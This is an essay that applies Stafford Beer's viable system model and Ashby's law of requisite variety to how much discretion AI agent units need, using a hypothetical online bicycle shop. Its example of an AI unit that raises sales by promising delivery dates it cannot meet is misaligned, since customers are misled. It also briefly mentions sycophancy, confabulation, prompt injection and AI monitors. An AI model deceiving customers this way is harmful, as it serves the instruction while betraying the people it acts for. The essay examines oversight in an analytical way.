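# Recursion, autonomy and cohesion in delegating to AI units

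## Variety, regulation and Beer's model of a viable system

The viable system model is a theory of organisation that the British management scientist Stafford Beer developed between the 1950s and the 1980s. It sets out five functions that, according to Beer, any organism or organisation needs to maintain an independent existence in a changing environment. Beer based the model on cybernetics, the study of regulation in animals, machines and social groups, and in particular on a theorem by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby about how many different responses a regulator needs. Beer wrote mainly for people who run firms and governments, but anyone who hands work to AI now also has to direct something too complicated to supervise in detail.

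Suppose a woman owns an online shop for bicycle parts, with branches for customers in Germany, France and Spain. An AI agent manages the business for her. (An AI agent is a program that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as e-mail or a payment account.) This lead agent directs three groups of agents, one for each country, which answer customers, set prices and order stock. Together the groups send 3,000 messages a day, and the owner has time to read about sixty. The lead agent reads more, but it too works mostly from summaries. How much must the owner and the lead agent leave the country groups to decide for themselves?

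An AI unit is an agent, or a group of agents, with a task and the means to pursue it under a supervising layer; each country group is one. Its discretion is the set of decisions it makes without anyone above it deciding the case. Oversight is whatever the owner, or an agent acting for her, does to find out what a unit is doing and to correct or stop it. A unit is aligned if it pursues what the people it acts for want, including in cases they did not foresee. A group that raises sales by promising delivery dates it cannot meet has followed the instruction to raise sales but is not aligned. A unit's good behavior under close oversight does not show that it is aligned, and a well aligned unit may need hardly any oversight.

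### Variety

Comparing what a supervisor can handle with what comes at her requires a measure of complexity. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) measures complexity by variety. The variety of a set is the number of distinguishable elements in it, so the row c, b, c, a, c, c, a, b, c, b, b, a has twelve letters and a variety of three. The variety of a system is the number of distinguishable states it can be in. If a customer's order can be paid or unpaid, shipped or not, and under guarantee or not, it has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states.

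Ashby also measured variety in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number. The logarithm is convenient because multiplying the number of states only adds to the number of bits. Eight states make 3 bits, and one more yes-or-no fact about the order doubles the states to sixteen but adds only one bit.

Variety depends on the observer. In Ashby's example, a semaphore has two arms, each of which can take eight positions. An observer close enough to tell the arms apart sees 64 signals (6 bits), while a distant one who can't tell which arm is which sees only 36 (about 5.2 bits). The shop owner is like the distant observer, because she can distinguish fewer of her agents' states than someone closer to their work could.

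In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer pointed out that forty lightbulbs, each on or off, can show more than a million million patterns, yet forty yes-or-no distinctions are enough to tell which pattern is showing. Recognising a pattern is therefore fairly easy, but connecting patterns with actions is harder because the number of possible rules grows so fast. With two on-off inputs and two on-off outputs there are four input patterns, and each may lead to any of four output patterns, which makes 4⁴ = 256 possible rules of behaviour. With three of each there are 8⁸, or 16,777,216. Beer concluded that a complete analysis of the connections is out of the question for a control system of realistic size, however fast the computer.

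### Ashby's law

Ashby derived his law from a game between a source of disturbances and a regulator. The source picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome. The small table below has six disturbances (say, six kinds of complaint) and only two responses (say, a refund and a replacement).

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
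|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

No letter appears twice in the same column, so the same response to different disturbances always gives different outcomes. A regulator that always responds with A allows all six outcomes. One that responds with A to disturbances 1, 2 and 3, and with B to the rest, limits the outcomes to a, b and c.

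There must be at least three outcomes. Any one outcome occurs at most once in each of the two columns, so it can cover at most two rows, and six rows need at least 6 ÷ 2 = 3 outcomes. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, the variety of outcomes cannot fall below r/c. In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. The disturbances have 2.58 bits and the responses 1 bit, so the outcomes have at least 1.58 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of three. This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby summarized as "variety can destroy variety".

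The law gives a lower limit on the number of different outcomes, but a regulator may not be able to reach that limit. If column B held six new letters, g to l, there would be six outcomes whatever the regulator did. A small set of outcomes may also include bad ones. Ashby marks some outcomes as acceptable (for an animal, those in which it stays alive) and counts regulation as successful when every outcome is acceptable. If only a were acceptable in the table above, the regulator would succeed against disturbances 1 and 4 and fail against the other four.

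The condition about columns also matters because in practice one response often settles several different problems. A full refund resolves the complaint whether the customer ordered the wrong size, the wrong colour or too much. Ashby allowed for this kind of buffering, and a short web article, *The Law of Requisite Variety*, gives the result as V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances, R for the responses and K for the variety that buffering removes without any choice by the regulator. If each outcome occurred twice in every column, one outcome could cover four rows, and the minimum number of outcomes for six disturbances and two responses would drop from three to two.

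Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment. It is a mathematical fact about rectangular tables, so no new device can overturn it. A more capable AI model is still bound by it and can only bring more responses, or better chosen ones. To show that the law does not depend on the tabular form, he also proved a version using Shannon's entropy, which weights each state by how often it occurs, whereas a plain count treats a daily nuisance and a once-a-year disaster alike. If one of the six complaints makes up 90 per cent of cases and the others 2 per cent each, the disturbances carry about 0.7 bits instead of the 2.58 given by a plain count. The regulator's average day is then much easier, though one of the rare complaints may still do the most harm.

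A regulator also has to learn which disturbance has occurred, and its capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers keep him informed, each sending 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, while the enemy's variety is ten million. Even if he knew everything the enemy was doing, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. The bicycle shop's owner, with her sixty messages out of 3,000, is in a similar position.

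A person who delegates may still get the outcome she wants. Ashby distinguished control from regulation. In his scheme, a controller chooses which outcome to aim at, and a regulator that obeys the controller deals with the disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without dealing with any disturbances herself. This depends on the regulator's obedience, which Ashby assumed but which is in doubt with AI units.

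### Attenuation and amplification

Beer (1989), in *The Viable System Model*, derived from Ashby two remedies for a regulator that has less variety than its task demands. One can attenuate the variety that reaches the regulator, which means reducing it, or amplify the variety of what the regulator can do. Most real arrangements do some of each. The owner attenuates when she reads a daily summary instead of the messages, or sells forty products instead of four thousand. She amplifies when she writes a returns policy that the agents apply to thousands of cases, or when she takes on agents at all.

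Attenuation discards distinctions, and nobody can recover them from what is left. Beer's example is a factory that adds up the output of three shifts before costing it. The accountant has a third as many figures to handle, but can't tell from the total which shift went wrong. Beer thought this loss acceptable as long as people chose it deliberately and remembered having done so.

Amplification can add variety in the wrong place. Beer observed that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so a finer diagnosis did little to help manage the illness. Similarly, a dashboard that sorts the agents' messages into two hundred categories is of little use to an owner who can only let the agents continue or switch them off. Some short messages do amplify well. For example, a map reference lets the recipient work out a great deal, but Beer denied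 that an order to cut all costs by 10 per cent does the same.

Beer held that there must be enough variety in the parties themselves, in the channels between them, and at each boundary where someone must translate a message into other terms. By Beer's account, Ashby accepted this for channels and translation but doubted that his law applied to a comparison of the two parties alone. Beer thought Ashby underrated his discovery.

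### How Beer came to the model

Beer, born in London in 1926, left a degree at University College London for the army in 1944 and never returned to formal education, according to INFORMS's *Brief Biography*. In 1947 and 1948 he ran an experimental unit of 180 young soldiers, none of whom could read. They often could not do a sum such as 4 + 3, but they kept score at darts without trouble. The unit as a whole seemed organic to him and its visitors. This led him to guess that the same regularities might hold for an individual, a group and the larger body the group belongs to.

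Beer applied the guess in the steel industry. He was production controller and head of operational research at the steelmaker Samuel Fox from 1949 to 1956, then ran operational research and cybernetics for its parent, United Steel, until 1961. *IFORS' Operational Research hall of fame Stafford Beer* lists these posts, followed by a consultancy, a publishing company and, from 1970, independent work until his death in 2002. His first book, *Cybernetics and Management*, appeared in 1959. Around the same time, he mapped a mathematical model of the brain on to a company that made steel rods.

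Few readers could follow the set theory, so in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) Beer presented the model through the human nervous system. Some critics then took it for a loose analogy between brains and firms. Beer denied this. He had chosen the body as one system known to be viable, and he thought an amoeba would have led him to the same principles. *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) rebuilt the model from first principles without the physiology, and *Diagnosing the System* (1985) completed the trilogy. The largest application of the model, in Salvador Allende's Chile, ran from 1971 to 1973, and Beer described it in five chapters that he added to *Brain of the Firm* in 1981.

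Ashby's theorem has a proof, but Beer himself said that nobody can prove a model and that one can only go on trying to falsify it. In support of his own model he cited a long list of applications, from a bakery to national governments. Many were his own paid consultancy, and others were by colleagues and their students. He kept no systematic archive of them and did not claim that they had brought about massive change. He called his five functions necessary and sufficient for viability, but granted that dividing things up differently might have produced a different number. It seems fair to use them as a well-tried checklist.

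### The five systems

Beer numbered the functions and called each a "system". Systems Two to Five form the metasystem, which serves and constrains the units of System One. Each system has a counterpart in the bicycle shop.

System One consists of the parts that do what the whole exists to do. In the shop, these operational units are the three country groups, each with its own customers and suppliers. Beer required each unit to be a viable system in its own right, which is his principle of recursion.

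System Two coordinates the operational units so that they do not compete for resources or keep over-correcting in response to one another. The shop uses a shared purchasing calendar for this. Without it, all three groups would see the same shortage of brake pads, order at once and end up with three times the stock they need.

System Three manages present operations. It looks at the operational units together, divides money and other resources among them and holds them to account. This gives the whole its cohesion but somewhat limits what each unit may do. The lead agent does this job by setting each group's monthly budget and comparing the results.

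System Four looks outward and ahead, and works out how the whole may have to adapt. A research agent in the shop follows new parts, competitors and changes in consumer law. Beer warned that without a System Four, the people at the top tend to return to day-to-day management, usually because that work earned them their promotion.

System Five, which the owner fills, settles policy and identity, meaning what the business is and what it will not do. She decides that the shop exists to keep old bicycles on the road, even where new accessories would earn more. She also has the last word when the lead agent proposes spending on this month's sales and the research agent proposes spending on next year's. Who belongs in System Five is not always obvious. Beer had put President Allende there in his model of Chile, but Allende told him that the place belonged to the people.

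## What the recursion principle says, and which units it covers

Beer held that if an organisational structure is recursive, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". He called this the recursive system theorem, and it led him to require that every operational unit be viable itself. The bicycle shop's German, French and Spanish groups would therefore each have to keep themselves going, in some sense, as well as sell parts. Beer's advice about autonomy concerns systems of this kind, so it covers AI units only if they are viable too.

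A structure is recursive if its parts repeat the arrangement of the whole. The German group, for example, would need agents to sell, a way to keep them from contradicting one another, a way to divide its budget, a way to monitor the German market and a settled purpose. Beer insisted that every level replicate the arrangement of functions exactly, though not their size or content. In *The Elemental Organisational Unit*, a recorded talk to managers and teachers, he said that the models of two different firms look the same "until you look at the close print".

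Each unit also has a local environment, which is part of the environment of the whole. The German group's environment includes German customers and couriers, who are also part of the shop's environment. According to Beer, the whole interacts with its environment only through its operational units and its System Four. If a new brake standard does not yet concern any of the three groups, the shop can learn of it only through the research agent.

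Beer added that every viable system belongs to an infinite number of chains. An employee is part of a firm, a family and perhaps a church. The German group is part of the shop, but if it runs on a model rented from an AI company, it is also part of a service with thousands of other customers. That company may replace the model overnight for reasons unrelated to the shop. A diagram that shows only the chain from owner to lead agent to country group leaves out this dependence on the AI company.

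### The levels in Chile

In November 1971 Beer wrote a paper for the Chilean government that set out a long chain of levels, which he later described in *Brain of the Firm*. In this chain, Chile was one of the world's nations, and its government was embedded in it. The government's operational units were the headquarters of its main functions, such as health, education, finance and industry. Industry contained sectors such as food and textiles, sectors contained firms, and firms contained plants. Below the plant came the department, the working group and the individual worker. Beer regarded all of these as viable systems.

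The same person could have different roles at neighbouring levels. Within the government, the President was System Five and the Minister of Economics ran one of several functions. Within industry, the minister was System Five, and within a single sector, an undersecretary and his committee had that role.

Industry soon had too many sectors for one management to deal with, and an extra level of four branches (heavy industry, light industry, consumer goods and materials) was added between industry and its sectors. Beer thought this was probably a political decision, but also sound cybernetics. Including the branches, there are eleven levels from the world of nations down to the worker, the number he gave in his talk. The number depends partly on design, since people can add a level wherever one layer has more units under it than it can handle.

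Using the same model throughout also saved work. Because every level reported its results as indices of the same form, one computer program could serve both the managers of a plant and the managers of a whole sector.

One link in the chain fits Beer's own theory badly. Operational units do what the whole exists to do, but a government mostly regulates a nation, which sounds like a metasystem's job. Elsewhere Beer treated the citizens, with the communities and firms they form, as the System One of the state. That seems the better reading, and it shows that even an expert can easily mistake a regulator for an operational unit.

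### Command, nesting and computer programs

Beer thought organisation charts served only to find out whom to blame, although a chain of levels looks like a chain of command. In his talk, he divided defence into army, navy and air force, the army into infantry, tanks and artillery, and then the artillery into field, anti-aircraft and heavy guns. He imagined the head of the army objecting to being put in a little box. Beer replied that the general's turn would come at the next step, when the army would be the whole system under study.

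A higher level deals with questions that the units below cannot settle from their own position, but it need not outrank them. Beer's example is a school timetable, which is logically above the timetable of each class even though nobody takes orders from it. One person may also work at two levels. For example, the head of a division who sits on the company's board helps write instructions that he later receives. In *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, Espejo and Gill attribute the model's limited fame among managers partly to its conflict with ideas about organisation that date back to the Industrial Revolution.

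Recursion also requires more than parts within parts. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly internally and only weakly with one another. His example was a building divided into well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. Heat evens out quickly within a cubicle, more slowly across a room and more slowly still across the building. The building is nearly decomposable, but it contains no viable systems because no cubicle regulates anything. Conversely, Beer counted steelworks departments as viable units even though they were so tightly linked that one department's best schedule upset the next one's.

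In programming, a procedure is recursive if it calls itself, usually on a smaller piece of the problem. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) extends this to AI agents. Its basic unit is a scaffold, a fixed program that controls language models and tools. A scaffold can call another scaffold or itself, and it resumes when that call returns. The depth of recursion is the number of these calls nested inside one another, not counting ordinary queries to a model. A program that summarises a book by calling itself on each chapter would be recursive in this sense. In Beer's recursion, all the levels work at the same time, and each continues for as long as it can instead of returning to a caller.

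### Definition, regularity or theorem

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), a study from Salford Business School, states the recursion theorem as a conditional: if a viable system contains another viable system, the organisational structure must be recursive. In this form, the theorem follows from Beer's model, because if every viable system has the five functions and one lies inside another, the functions occur at both levels. It does not follow that there is always another level.

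The version of the principle that applies only if there is a "recursive organisational structure" is close to a definition, because such a structure is one in which viable systems contain viable systems. But Beer also stated the principle without a condition, as true of every viable system, and offered it as the explanation of everything he had observed since his army days. *Brain of the Firm* makes the even bolder claim that all viable organisations are already built this way, whatever their charts show. We could learn something new about a particular organisation or AI system only from the unconditional claim, which is empirical, so evidence could count against it.

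Beer defended it with an idea from algebra. A homomorphism is a mapping that may merge many elements into one but preserves how they combine, so that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). Replacing each whole number by "odd" or "even" is an example. Adding 3 and 5 and then classifying the sum gives "even", and so does classifying each number first and applying the rule that odd plus odd makes even. Beer held that a brain, a firm and a bee colony all map onto his model in this way, with many details merged but the relations between functions intact. He therefore denied that the model was only an analogy.

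The algebra is sound, but it applies only after someone has decided which parts of the organisation correspond to which parts of the model. Treating the shop's purchasing calendar as System Two is a judgement that the mathematics cannot confirm. Beer repeated Ashby's remark that the Rock of Gibraltar makes a good model of the brain if one cares only about extension in space and time. Some mapping exists between any two systems. A mapping would be evidence if someone fixed its rules in advance and it then held for systems that survived and failed for systems that died.

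The applications that Beer cited in support went beyond management. The researcher Richard Foss mapped the cell, the annual plant and the honeybee colony on to the model and found that it fitted all three. But it is hard to see what would have counted as a misfit, because Beer allowed one function to be scattered over several departments, or to exist only in "rudimentary or even vestigial form". If a firm plainly lacked a function and was still trading, he could answer that it might still fail. A fair test would need a date by which such a firm ought to have failed, and Beer gave none. It seems best to treat the unconditional principle as a useful hypothesis about organisations that last.

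### Where the chain ends

Taken literally, the unconditional principle means that every viable system contains a smaller viable system. A viable shop would then have a viable part, which would have a smaller viable part, and so on without end. Each part is smaller than the one before, so none repeats, and the shop would need infinitely many parts. If the principle had no exceptions, nothing made of finitely many parts could be viable.

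Beer accepted that the series of nested viable systems is infinite, and wrote that it descends to cells and molecules and ascends to the planet and its universe. A cell is a plausible viable system, since it maintains itself and responds to its surroundings. It is much harder to say how a water molecule adapts, or what would count as its policy. At the other end, the universe has no environment in which to survive, and nothing contains it. The principle therefore fails at both ends of the series, and somewhere near the bottom there must be viable systems that have no viable parts.

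In his talk, Beer said that the chain of units in an organisation always ends in actual people. His example was the infantry, which he followed down through regiment, battalion, company and platoon to sections of soldiers. He added that "you don't have organisations of computers". That was true of the organisations his audience knew, but it was not part of his theory. In 1989 he wrote that the theory could apply to entirely inanimate systems and gave computer-based communication networks as an example. So he had no objection in principle to a viable system made of software.

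A viable system does not have to be self-sufficient. Beer's classic example was an eight-month foetus, which can live outside the womb, but only under many conditions. He also pointed out that nobody calls an astronaut unviable for wearing a space suit. Dependence on electricity and a data centre alone does not rule out an AI unit as a viable system.

### The test for an operational unit

Beer identified a system's operational units by asking what the system is there to do. When a group on his course proposed the minister's advisers as the operational units of education, he ruled them out because an education system is not there to advise, and suggested primary, secondary and tertiary education instead. A school's timetable is not an operational unit either. It belongs in System Two because it coordinates, keeping five hundred pupils from arriving at the same room. Beer also placed stock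 control for a chain of shops in System Two.

To pass the test, a part must do the right kind of work and also be viable. A till takes part in every sale, but it isn't viable because it can't find new customers when the old ones move away.

Whether a unit passes the test depends on which system one is studying. A supermarket chain may be a business in itself or the retail arm of a manufacturer, and its place in the model changes with that role. Advisers fail the test in an education ministry but pass it in a consulting firm, which exists to give advice. Beer recommended always looking at the levels directly above and below the one under study.

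The test also depends on people agreeing on the purpose of the whole. Beer admitted that purpose is something observers attribute to a system, and that they often attribute different ones. His most confused assignment concerned the purpose of a health service, on which every interested party had a different answer.

Fletcher and Khan apply the theorem to AI on a large scale, arguing that the most plausible route to artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like competence) is a recursive set of systems. Models would sit inside agents, agents inside platforms, platforms inside institutions, and institutions inside a framework of regulation and infrastructure. On this view, general intelligence would belong more to the whole arrangement than to any one model.

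Fletcher and Khan also interpret some faults of language models as signs of incomplete viability. They attribute sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, to a weak System Five, and confidently making things up to poor links between Systems Three and Four. They see prompt injection, in which hostile text takes control of an agent that reads it, as a weakness in Systems Two and Three. These comparisons are suggestive, but Fletcher and Khan do not measure any of the functions, and one could assign the faults differently. For example, making things up could just as well be a failure of System Four alone.

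Their chain does not establish that any AI unit is viable. A model sits inside an agent as an engine sits inside a car, and this is only nesting of the kind Simon described until someone shows that the model regulates itself. If anything, their diagnosis counts against viability, because they find today's models strong in operational work and weak in the higher functions. They similarly criticize the companies that build the models as too slow to govern their own products. Formal models of nested agents have a related difficulty. One can write equations in which every agent reduces the gap between what it expects and what it observes, with targets passing down and errors passing up. But these equations take the agents at the bottom as given, so they cannot be used to identify which AI systems qualify as agents.

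### Four AI cases

Suppose a customer asks the German group whether a brake pad fits a frame from 1987. The group creates a subagent, which searches the manufacturers' catalogues, returns an answer and then ends. The subagent passes the first half of Beer's test because it does the shop's real work. It fails the second half because it has no customers, resources or future of its own to look after, and if the catalogue site is down, the group has to find another way to get the answer. A short-lived unit can still fit the model, as an annual plant does according to Foss. The subagent is a call in the programmer's sense, and *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* describes exactly this arrangement, in which the caller waits and then resumes.

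A persistent agent with a memory and a budget is harder to judge. An example is a single agent that has run all the French business for a year, keeping notes on suppliers and deciding how to spend €5,000 a month. Memory alone does not make it a viable system. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) still places agents that remember a session and pursue a goal on the lower levels of its scale of AI systems. Having all five functions in one program does not count against the agent, because Beer let one person or department perform several of them. Having no viable systems inside it does not rule it out either, since every chain of nested systems has to end somewhere.

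The best evidence would come from an unplanned disturbance. Suppose the main French supplier goes bankrupt while the owner is away and the lead agent is busy elsewhere. If the French agent notices, finds other suppliers, moves money from advertising to stock and keeps its promises to customers, it is viable in the limited sense that a small subsidiary is. If it keeps sending orders to the bankrupt supplier until the lead agent steps in, it is only a tool that retains information. The same software might pass this test in a quiet market and fail it in a turbulent one. The test does not settle whether anybody should want such an agent to care about its own survival.

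An AI monitor that reads the groups' messages and flags false delivery promises fails at the first step, because the shop exists to keep old bicycles on the road and checking messages only supports that work. The monitor belongs with System Three, for which Beer provided a separate auditing channel called System Three Star. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) also places generative AI that helps universities judge the quality of their own research with System Three. The AI supplements System Three's oversight, while the academic units under assessment are the viable subsystems. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat the shop's monitor as a self-regulating unit, however capable it is. In a company that sells monitoring to other firms, the same program would be doing what the company exists to do, and whether it is viable would be an open question.

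The last case is a team of one person and several agents. Suppose the owner hires a mechanic in Seville to run the Spanish business with four agents. The team sells parts, and the mechanic can look ahead, settle disputes between the agents and decide what the team will not do. This is the easiest of the four cases to accept as an operational unit. It also satisfies the wording of the theorem, because a person is a viable system and the team contains one. But Beer's model is stricter than that wording. He wanted every operational part of the team to be viable, so each of the four agents would have to pass the test separately.

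The team's viability may also rest entirely on the mechanic. Beer knew of businesses that failed after losing the one man who brought in 85 per cent of their sales. If the Spanish business keeps running through the mechanic's month of sick leave and handles new problems as well as old ones, the agents supply some of the regulation themselves. If it stops in the first week, the operational unit was just the mechanic, using the four agents as tools.

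## Why operational units must absorb most variety themselves

An owner could in principle make every decision for an operational unit, even one that would survive without her. Beer thought this hopeless in practice. He wrote that a firm would soon grind to a halt if its senior managers had to think about every smallest decision, and that the same reasoning holds for the body. Large parts of both must therefore be autonomous, which for him meant responsible for their own regulation. The reasoning combines Ashby's law with some facts about overseers:

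1. The environment presents more variety than any overseer can handle.
2. Variety that no response matches shows up in the outcomes.
3. Only the operational units are close enough to the disturbances to respond in time.
4. Therefore most regulation must happen in the operational units.

Beer's claim that no computer could analyse all the connections in a realistic control system gives no reason to move decisions from the bicycle shop's owner to its German group, although it seems to support the first premise. For a small firm with 300 on-off inputs and 300 on-off outputs, he put the task at 300 × 2³⁰⁰ bits, which is more than 10⁹². He used a physical limit on computing of 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of matter, under which a computer as heavy as the earth, running for the whole of the earth's history, could have handled only about 10⁹² bits. The calculation rules out an exhaustive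 search for the best rule by anyone, including the owner and the group, so a comparison of workloads is more useful.

Beer held that the varieties of managers, operations and environment tend to become equal whatever anyone does, and that good design lets this happen with the least damage to people and the least cost. If the shop can't answer 3,000 messages a day, it will lose some customers, who will give up writing, until the number of messages matches what it can answer.

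The body's reflexes illustrate the claim about timing. When someone prods a sleeper's leg, the leg withdraws without the sleeper waking, because the signal goes only to the spinal cord and back. Beer found similar reflexes in industry. One department's productivity fell as stock built up in another department, twenty miles away, that serviced it, and rose again as the stock shrank. The adjustment took about one eight-hour shift, whereas a team of scientists needed at least three days to obtain and evaluate proper measurements. Foremen usually kept each other informed over tea or by telephone, though in a few cases Beer never discovered how the news travelled. A manager who waited for the measurements would have responded to a situation that had already passed.

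Slow paperwork matters less with AI units, because a supervisor can receive an agent's complete records at once. But an agent that has exchanged forty messages with a supplier can draw on all of them when it chooses its next step, whereas a human owner has to read them first. An AI supervisor can read them much faster, so the claim that only the units can respond in time is weaker when an AI oversees them.

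### A thousand agents and one person

Suppose the shop grows to 1,000 agents, each making 60 decisions an hour, and the owner can judge 30 an hour. The agents then make 60,000 decisions an hour, of which she can judge at most one in 2,000. Judging every decision from a single hour would take her 2,000 hours, or fifty working weeks. If the agents had to wait for her each time, each could make one decision about every 33 hours.

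She might put two layers of supervisors in between, with 100 in the lower layer and 10 in the upper. The number of cases must still shrink by a factor of 2,000 on the way up, but now in three steps. If the factor is the same at each step, it is the cube root of 2,000, or about 12.6. Each level below the owner then settles about 92 per cent of the cases that reach it and passes on the other 8 per cent.

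| Level | Cases arriving per hour | Cases per head | Cases settled there | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents | 60,000 | 60 | 55,238 | 92.1% |
| 100 supervisors | 4,762 | 48 | 4,384 | 7.3% |
| 10 senior supervisors | 378 | 38 | 348 | 0.6% |
| Owner | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.05% |

The split need not be even. If the supervisors worked at the owner's pace, the lower layer could take only 3,000 cases an hour, and the agents would have to settle the other 95 per cent. At the other extreme, the owner could hire 1,000 AI supervisors that work as fast as the agents and refer every case to them. The agents would then have no discretion, and the supervisors would settle 99.95 per cent of the cases. Extra layers leave the owner's share unchanged, but they change who settles the other cases and perhaps how well, since supervisors make errors too.

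Counting decisions, as these figures do, overstates the task when, as Beer noted, some states are more likely than others. Suppose the owner would approve 99 per cent of the decisions and reject 1 per cent. Each verdict then carries about 0.08 bits, so 60,000 independent verdicts carry about 4,850 bits instead of 60,000. That is still about 160 times what she can convey in thirty yes-or-no answers.

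Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that run on the company's Claude models. People had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, which fits the argument from capacity. Another is that complex tasks may come more from experienced users, who tend to leave agents alone. Both percentages are far above 0.05, but "some involvement" can mean much less than judging the case. Claude also classified the actions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

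### Bar-Yam's limit on hierarchical control

The decisions discussed so far have been separate ones, but an organisation must also coordinate the actions of many units. In *Complexity rising*, the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam (2002) argued that a hierarchy limits this coordination too. If one person controls a group's collective behaviour, the group cannot behave in a more complex way than that person can.

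Bar-Yam measures complexity by the number of independent behaviours an observer can see at a given scale. If a thousand people mill about in a square, someone standing among them has a thousand movements to describe. From a distance the movements cancel out, and the crowd seems to stay where it is. If the same people march in step, they make one movement that is visible from far away. Neither crowd does anything complex as a whole. Complex behaviour by the whole crowd would require groups of various sizes to do different things that fit together, as muscle cells do when a person walks, but coordinating the parts makes them less independent.

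In an idealised hierarchy, units communicate only through their superiors. When one part's actions affect another, a superior must account for the effect, or nobody will coordinate the two. The person at the top has to do this for the largest parts, so the coordinated behaviour of the whole cannot be more complex than one person can represent. A hierarchy does increase scale. In a Roman legion, thousands of men carried out a commander's few manoeuvres. A production line demands more of its managers, because the workers do different things that must fit together.

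Bar-Yam (2011), in *Human Civilization II*, applies the limit to an organisation's behaviour "at its own scale". The agents' 60,000 small decisions can therefore vary freely, provided the owner does not have to coordinate them. She can cut every price by 10 per cent with one order, but she could not personally direct a plan in which each of 1,000 agents keeps adjusting its prices to the stock of all the others. If the market requires such a plan, the units must work it out among themselves, because escalating to her will not help. Bar-Yam thus extends Beer's argument from the disturbances that each unit meets to those that arise between units.

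Bar-Yam grants that real organisations escape the limit through lateral links, like those between the foremen. Beer had seen managers ban such links because they seemed to undermine central authority. He also feared that automation would cut them, since computers do not "develop the trick of shouting to each other across the void". AI agents can write to one another, so that worry is outdated, but a designer who routes every message through a lead agent recreates the problem. The limit also assumes that the controller coordinates case by case. A few traffic rules let thousands of drivers coordinate their own movements, although no official could describe the result in detail.

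### Narrower tasks

The owner can reduce the variety before anyone has to regulate it. She might sell only brake parts and forbid the agents to negotiate with suppliers. If this cut each agent's decisions from 60 an hour to 15, the total would fall to 15,000 an hour, and the share she could judge herself would rise from 0.05 to 0.2 per cent. The AI units would still have to settle the other 99.8 per cent. To judge everything herself, she would have to shrink the business to 30 decisions an hour, which is half of what a single agent made before the cut.

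Restricting an agent limits the effect of each decision more than it reduces the number of decisions. An agent that may only refund or replace has fewer ways to go wrong than one that may choose among eight remedies. A €50 limit on refunds caps the loss from a bad decision without changing how many decisions the agent makes.

The restrictions reduce flexibility. Neel Kant (2025), in *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio*, applies Beer's model to AI agents and compares an assembly line with a human worker. The line makes one product faster, but the worker can make more kinds of product. Maintaining variety takes resources, so Kant recommends reducing it when a system no longer needs it, but also adapting before the environment demands more than the system can handle. A shop that stops selling gears still has customers who want them. Beer had the same complaint about managers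 who ask for a simple control system that cannot go wrong. He argued that "far from not going wrong they cannot go right", because such controls have too little variety for their surroundings.

### Outcomes that matter

Much of the variety in outcomes, such as the exact wording of the shop's e-mails, does no harm and needs no regulation. Some disturbances also share a cause with the response that offsets them. Beer called this common cause a coenetic variable, a term he borrowed from biology. Heavy snow, for example, delays the shop's couriers but also keeps cyclists at home, so fewer of them need parts. The shop's management may then seem better at regulating than it is.

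How much variety a unit must handle also depends on how often it may fail. Bar-Yam argued that the minimum complexity of a system rises with the probability of success demanded of it. Some species have millions of offspring per parent while their populations stay about the same size, so nearly all the offspring must die. An owner who tests a hundred advertisements and needs only one to work can likewise use fairly crude units, but she can't accept that failure rate when handling customers' payments.

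Suppose she judges only the decisions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic found that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, 480 of the 60,000 hourly decisions would be irreversible. She could judge 30 of them, or one in sixteen, compared with one in 2,000 of all decisions. The AI units would have to settle the other 450. Sixteen people could judge all the irreversible decisions of 1,000 agents, and one person could do so for about 62 agents.

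The figure of 0.8 per cent is surely too low for the shop. Nearly half of the actions Anthropic studied were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of their work. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an e-mail to a customer, and the country groups send thousands of those.

Someone also has to pick out the irreversible decisions. If the sorting is right 99 times in 100, it misses about 5 of the 480 irreversible decisions each hour and wrongly flags about 595 of the other 59,520. The owner would receive about 1,070 cases an hour, more than half of them false alarms. Deciding whether to escalate also takes discretion, which the agents would have to use 60,000 times an hour. If the owner gave the sorting to a separate monitor, the monitor would have to use that discretion.

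### Rules made in advance

A distant overseer can respond in time by setting a rule, because she then makes the decision before the case arises. Suppose the returns policy and the owner's other rules fully determine 95 per cent of cases. Of the 3,000 that remain each hour, she judges 30 and the AI units settle 2,970 on their own judgement. If we count the fully determined cases as decided from above, the units have discretion over 4.95 per cent of all decisions, down from 99.95 per cent. This is the most serious objection to the claim that units must have discretion over most of what they do.

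Beer's arithmetic of lightbulbs helps explain why rules are so powerful, since thirty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in more than a billion. An owner who spends an hour on thirty policy questions may therefore influence far more than one who spends it on thirty refunds. Beer thought managers already work roughly like this, indicating which end of a range the solution lies towards and leaving staff to act on that until they cannot decide without a further answer.

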